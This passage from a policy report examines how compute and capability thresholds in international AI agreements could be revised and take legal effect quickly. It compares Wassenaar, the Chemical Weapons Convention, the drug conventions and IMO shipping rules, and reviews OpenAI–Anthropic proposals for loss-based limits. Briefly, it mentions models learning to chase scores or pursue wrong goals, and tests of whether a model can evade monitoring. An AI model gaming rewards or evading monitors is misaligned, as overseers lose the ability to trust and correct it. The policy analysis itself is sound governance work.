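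AI progress appears to have accelerated further in 2026. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models improved on certain tasks about twice as fast that year as before. METR's researchers thought that the growing use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. If they are right, forecasts based on past growth could fail when accuracy matters most.

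The capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026). A regime that takes 21 months to adopt a capability threshold would therefore need a test that can still tell the best models apart at the end of that time.

### Limits that depend on safeguards

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed thresholds that would move when safeguards improved. Pachocki opened the exchange on 22 November by publishing the loss of every main OpenAI model since GPT-3.5. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower values are better. OpenAI reports it for models that have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training.

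GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and he expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. They would then agree on the next limit.

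Eight days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made this company policy in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggest basing the condition for passing the first limit on how well developers can monitor a model. They also say that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Common standards would spread that burden across developers.

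Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because developers can greatly improve a model in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

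| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also argues that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would instead combine several safeguards, including capability tests after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. Under his proposal, developers would also wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

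The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had listed the failure to capture reasoning as one of four weaknesses of perplexity, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan's table is strong evidence against using loss alone, which OpenAI had not proposed. They still disagree about whether a limit on loss would add enough to other tests to justify the pressure it would create towards reinforcement learning.

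Companies' results are also hard to compare because companies test on different texts and divide text into different units. One solution is to use the same texts and units. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft did this when it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported 0.819. Microsoft suggested measuring bits per byte in future, which would allow comparisons between models that use different units.

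A limit of this kind avoids much of the forecasting problem. Developers would have to stop at an agreed value, whether they reached it in five months or five years, and stay there until they met the safety condition, so nobody would need to guess g. Companies could also commit to it without waiting for a plenary or a national rule. They would still have to agree on the limit before anyone crossed it, and the time for that may be short.

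Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell at about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and at about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 33 months at the earlier rate and less than five at the later one. At the later rate, loss would fall by 0.27 over a total lag of 21 months, more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and the model that produced the groundbreaking mathematics.

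The later rate comes from less than a year of data on one company's models. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, which might not produce the same gains every year. Loss also cannot keep falling in a straight line, because some of any text is unpredictable, which sets a minimum loss whose value is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in ability as models approach that minimum, so a slower fall in loss would not necessarily give regulators more time.

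### Chip suppliers, end-use controls and slower growth

These delays are less of a concern for chip thresholds because only a few countries make advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. Delays in those countries matter most, and their governments can act without waiting for all 42 Wassenaar members, as the United States did in October 2022.

It does much less for the other two kinds of threshold, which apply to what developers do with chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not belong to the leading laboratories, so many other owners could use better algorithms on existing chips. Suppliers could build meters into new chips to count operations. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and deploying them widely enough would take four more years. The total of five and a half to eight years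 is longer than almost any lag in the official records. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chipmaking may not last.

Catch-all controls on end use could fill some of the gaps. They don't depend on a TPP limit, but an official has to know, for example, that a particular buyer is building a cluster for a weapons programme. Ansari finds that the chip controls provide no way to verify how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, or to stop a restricted customer from renting equivalent computing power through the cloud.

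Cloud companies could do some of this checking. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs, with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, and a customer can also divide a job among several providers. End-use controls are therefore most useful against buyers already under suspicion, while a threshold is meant to catch the others.

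Growth in training compute may also slow. Developers have lengthened their training runs about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach the longest worthwhile duration, about nine months, around 2027. If other trends continued, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and the drift over 21 months from 17-fold to about nine-fold. Developers could compensate by using more chips, as long as they could get them. If the leading laboratories come to use most of the world's AI computing power, their growth will depend on total chip production. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the drift over 21 months would be fivefold.

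That would be a big improvement, but it would still be well above the doubling that negotiators faced over a similar period with computers in the 1990s. A slowdown would also do little to stop algorithms from improving, and Anthropic has already built frontier models with less computation than California's threshold. If regulators counted on one, training runs might stop outgrowing their threshold while more of the dangerous models fell below it.

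## Agreements that set a date for national effect, and what an AI body could copy

Wassenaar members choose when to change their laws, but some other agreements fix a date on which a technical change binds every member, whether or not its parliament has acted. A fixed date makes the delay predictable for governments, but companies may still have to wait for national law to change. Five years after a change to the lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention became binding, the treaty's staff could confirm that it had national effect in only 43% of member states.

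### Nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and bans chemical weapons altogether. It also lists chemicals in three schedules, which carry duties to declare certain facilities and admit inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the system. Under Article XV, any member can propose a change to the schedules, and each step of the process has a time limit.

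| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Director-General evaluates the proposal | 60 days from receipt |
| Executive Council, a body of 41 elected states, makes a recommendation | 90 days from receipt |
| Any member may object | 90 days from the recommendation |
| An approved change takes effect | 180 days after the Director-General notifies members |

If nobody objects, a proposal can become binding about 360 days after the Director-General receives it. A single objection would block a proposal in Wassenaar, but under this procedure it only ends the automatic approval. The proposal then goes to the Conference, the yearly meeting of all members, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

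The first change to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules came after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing such agents that October, and Russia later made its own proposal. The Executive Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019. CBW Events (2019) reported that Russia and Burundi objected on 9 April, so both proposals went to the Conference, which adopted them by consensus on 27 November. The Director-General notified members on 10 December, and OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) gives 7 June 2020 as the binding date. Without an objection, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about eight months earlier.

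Some governments met the date exactly. Australia's amended regulations took effect on 7 June, according to *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*, by its foreign ministry, DFAT. India published its notice on 13 May to apply from 7 June, according to Enviliance's *India publishes notification to add toxic chemicals* (2020). The American rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2021), took effect on 7 January 2021, seven months late and 407 days after the Conference. BIS had put its first rule for the December 2019 Wassenaar plenary into force three months earlier, although no treaty obliged it to.

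Many others were much later, or may never have acted. In its annual count, OPCW (2025) found that the change had national effect in 82 of the 193 member states, including 21 of 29 in the Western group and 13 of 52 in Africa. Another 12 were still amending their laws, and the remaining 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Slow updating does not explain the whole shortfall, because 27 members had no legislation under the treaty to update. But of the 166 members with legislation, only about half covered the new agents.

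OPCW's *Overview of the Status of the Implementation of Article VII* (2021) lists mostly mundane reasons for the delay: other priorities, poor coordination between ministries, a lack of people who can draft the law, and staff turnover. In some countries a draft law had existed for more than ten years, and the OPCW had to restart its legal help with new officials.

How a country's law refers to the schedules also matters. The OPCW found that some countries copy them into a statute, others copy them into regulations or a national control list, and others refer directly to the treaty's list. Canada had copied them into its statute. WorldECR's *Canada adds Salisbury attack chemicals to control list* (2020) reported that the Canadian government introduced a bill in March 2020 to delete the copy and refer to the list on the OPCW's website instead.

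The delay was less dangerous than the count suggests, because the treaty's general definitions already covered Novichok agents before they were listed. The binding date also had its own effects, because a state already working with the new chemicals at an undeclared facility had to declare the facility by 2 October 2020 to continue the work, and inspectors could record a failure to declare. An AI agreement could likewise include a general duty that covers unlisted dangers and reporting duties that apply to governments before they update their national laws.

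An AI body could also copy the OPCW's count, the kind of record GAO wanted the export control regimes to keep. The OPCW compiles the count from a yearly questionnaire, which 136 members answered for the 2025 report.

### Drugs

The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides which substances to control under the three UN drug conventions of 1961, 1971 and 1988. It first receives an expert assessment, from the World Health Organization for drugs and from the International Narcotics Control Board for the chemicals used to make them. The Commission then votes, so no single state has a veto. Decisions under the 1961 convention bind each party when it receives notice from the UN, while those under the other two take effect 180 days after the UN sends notice.

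On 16 March 2017 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs added NPP and ANPP, two chemicals used to make the opioid fentanyl, to the 1988 convention's stricter list. The decision took effect on 18 October, 216 days later. The United States had controlled NPP since 2007 and ANPP since 2010. The European Commission adopted the matching EU act on 26 February 2018, 131 days after the decision took effect, and Parliament and the Council still had to examine it.

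The 1971 convention lets a government opt out of some of the usual controls if it declares within the 180 days that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying them all, but it must still apply a minimum set. The 1961 convention lets the Commission put a substance under provisional control while the World Health Organization completes its assessment. Both provisions would suit an AI threshold.

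### Ships

Conventions under the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, have long used tacit acceptance. A committee adopts an amendment, which takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The amendment therefore doesn't have to wait for dozens of parliaments to ratify it.

The safety convention, SOLAS, normally gives governments two years to object to an amendment. A two-thirds majority of those voting can shorten this to as little as one year, according to the text reproduced by i-law. The amendment fails if more than a third of governments object, or if the objectors control at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends, for all governments that have not objected.

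MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, allows at least ten months for objections to an amendment and six more before it enters into force. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, describes such amendments as usually uncontentious and values the certainty of a known date. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* includes a duty on captains to report containers lost at sea, which few people would oppose.

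The fixed periods are long, however. At a session that ended on 1 May 2026, the IMO's environment committee created a zone in the North-East Atlantic where ships' emissions will be limited. The zone enters into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months later, and the limits apply 12 months after that, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026). This 28-month delay is more than twice the EU's usual lag for a Wassenaar decision.

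SOLAS can be slower still. Barring exceptional circumstances, its amendments now take effect only every four years, next on 1 January 2028 (*Future IMO and ILO Legislation* (2025)). At least 18 months must pass between adoption and effect, so an ordinary amendment adopted after 1 July 2026 has to wait until January 2032. This calendar suits shipyards, which need stable rules for ships they will deliver years later, but it would be too slow for a number that has to be updated as AI advances.

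National law can also lag behind these dates. Since 2015, Britain has dealt with this by letting ministers write shipping regulations that refer to the international text as it changes. Ministers still present the changes to Parliament, as with the UK government's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2026). Inspectors in foreign ports can also detain ships that break the conventions, so a flag state that is slow to change its law cannot fully protect its fleet from a new rule. An AI developer can train a model at home without facing a comparable foreign inspection.

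Tacit acceptance does not make agreement easier. In October 2025 the IMO was due to adopt its Net-Zero Framework, which would charge large ships that do not switch to cleaner fuels. Before the meeting, the United States threatened tariffs and port taxes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. The members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn. In May 2026, IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reported that nearly 100 delegations had spoken on the matter. The committee later decided not to resume the special session planned for 4 December, so the framework was again not adopted. Negotiations will continue in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). The EU and Britain already have similar rules, so European shipowners face stricter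 requirements than their competitors.

Several delegations also wanted to replace tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC Meeting Fails to Adopt Net Zero Framework* explains that, under their proposal, an amendment could not enter into force until two-thirds of governments, representing at least half of world tonnage, had formally accepted it. A procedure that binds states automatically probably makes opponents fight harder before the vote, because they have little chance to stall afterwards, so some of the time saved in implementation may be spent reaching the decision.

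### One threshold change, four designs

Suppose the members of an AI agreement require a licence for any training run above 10^26 operations. Better algorithms then cut the computation needed for a dangerous capability to a third, and on 1 March 2030 one member proposes lowering the threshold by the same proportion, to 3.3 × 10^25. The plenary on 1 December is willing to adopt the proposal.

| Route | New threshold applies | Months from proposal |
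|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar decision, then the usual EU lag | 1 December 2031 | 21 |
| Dynamic reference with 60 days' notice | 30 January 2031 | 11 |
| Tacit acceptance, chemical-weapons periods | 24 February 2031 | 12 |
| Same, after one objection | 30 May 2031 | 15 |
| Tacit acceptance, MARPOL periods | 1 April 2032 | 25 |
| Formula with quarterly steps | 1 January 2031 | 10 |
| Provisional effect | 30 May 2030 | 3 |

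With a dynamic reference, the new threshold binds developers as soon as the notice period ends. Nine of the 11 months pass before the plenary, so more frequent meetings or a vote by correspondence would save more time than a shorter notice period.

Tacit acceptance could include an opt-out for states that object in time. Its dates in the table mark only when governments become bound. If a member then took seven months to change its own rules, as the United States did for the nerve agents, its developers would be bound after 19 months, only two months sooner than under the Wassenaar route. The MARPOL version takes longer than the Wassenaar route even before any national delay.

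A formula avoids a new decision altogether. The original agreement might cut the threshold to a third every year in four equal steps:

threshold after n quarters = 10^26 / 3^(n/4)

The first step, on 1 April 2030, lowers it to about 7.6 × 10^25, and the fourth completes the cut. American merger law has a simple version of this. Since 2005, regulators have adjusted its main notification threshold each year in line with gross national product, without needing a vote in Congress each time. The threshold was originally $50 million and had reached $126.4 million in 2025.

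But gross national product is an official statistic, and nobody publishes an equivalent for the efficiency of AI algorithms. If the computation needed for the capability fell fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be 2.8 times too high after two years. If it fell only twofold, the threshold would be 2.25 times too low and cover many harmless runs. A formula works better for a trend that states can measure, such as the size of the largest training runs, but even then states would need a way to replace the formula's growth rate.

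Under the provisional design, a technical panel has 60 days to assess the proposal, and the new threshold applies 30 days later. Each state must then confirm the threshold within a year, or it lapses in that state. American drug law has a similar procedure. After 30 days' notice, the government can place a dangerous substance under the strictest controls for two years, and can extend this by a year. The provisional design is by far the fastest route, but states should use it only to tighten a threshold. If they don't confirm a stricter limit, a developer has lost some months, but nobody can undo a training run that a provisionally loosened limit allowed.

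Combining these designs seems stronger than using any one alone. Tacit acceptance sets the date when governments are bound, a dynamic reference carries the change into national law, and provisional effect covers urgent cases. A formula could make routine adjustments. The chemical-weapons record suggests that the dynamic reference is the most important part to insist on, and states could be required to have one in force before joining.

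### What proposals for AI agreements say

Published proposals are clearer about who should set a threshold than about when a new one becomes binding. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global pause that relies on an expert panel to revise thresholds regularly, with a substantial safety margin because capability tests are imprecise. In their section on thresholds, they do not specify how the panel would vote, whether a government could reject its threshold, or how long countries would have to update their laws. The EU procedure they cite as an example works because EU law already binds companies in every member state, whereas an international panel would have no such law to rely on.

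They also name the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement among their models. Of the two, only the convention sets a date for national effect and lets a majority overcome an objection.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that a governing body needs strong technical expertise to follow breakthroughs and anticipate risks. They leave it to future research to determine which decisions an international AI institution should make and how. OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits depends on developers agreeing among themselves, so it doesn't set a date for national effect either.

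### Objections

Parliaments may reasonably refuse to let a foreign committee decide what becomes a crime at home. They could keep some control by writing limits into the law, such as accepting automatic changes only between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and requiring a new vote for anything outside that range. They could also reserve the right to reject a change within 60 days. They would still have meaningfully less control than if they voted on every number in a control list, but few parliaments do that now.

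Constitutions may set stricter limits. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court declined to treat exemption decisions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as law that American courts could enforce. The treaty's members had agreed to the exemptions after the United States joined, and the court reasoned in part that enforcing them would raise doubts about delegating legislative power to an international body. A law that refers directly to an AI body's threshold could meet the same objection.

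Congress could order an agency to publish each agreed threshold as an American rule within 30 days, unless the agency gives reasons for refusing. This would add little delay, and the rule would be an American decision under an American statute. Australia and India met the nerve-agent date by issuing their own regulations and notices, so countries can meet a deadline without giving international decisions automatic effect.

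Industry capture is harder to prevent, because the people who understand training runs mostly work for the companies that a threshold would restrict. The US government relied on a mistaken industry prediction for its 2002 computer limit. An AI body could bar panel members from holding shares in developers and publish the evidence behind each threshold. The panel would also need a legal right to see how much computation developers use, since neither measure would give it its own data.

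When changes take effect automatically, mistakes also reach every member at once. If the surveillance-software definition of December 2013 had followed the chemical-weapons timetable, it would have bound all members by mid-2014, almost a year before the American public consultation exposed its faults. A fast procedure is safer for changing a number than for changing a definition. Members can judge a change in a threshold from 10^26 to 3.3 × 10^25 fairly quickly, but a new definition of "training run" should go through a slower procedure with public comment. Unlike Wassenaar, an AI body could publish its drafts at the start of the objection period, so that outsiders have time to find errors.

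An opt-out could defeat the arrangement if the states with the most AI computing power used it. Shipping law deals with this by counting tonnage as well as governments, so an amendment cannot take effect if states with half the world's tonnage object. Panama and Liberia, whose ship registries are among the largest in the world, opposed the Net-Zero Framework in December 2026. If an AI agreement counted computing power in the same way, the United States could probably block any change alone, since it had about three-quarters of the AI supercomputer performance in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset. Without such a rule, the United States might not join. An AI agreement could adapt a compromise from the 1971 drug convention, under which a state that rejects a new threshold would still have to report the training runs above it.
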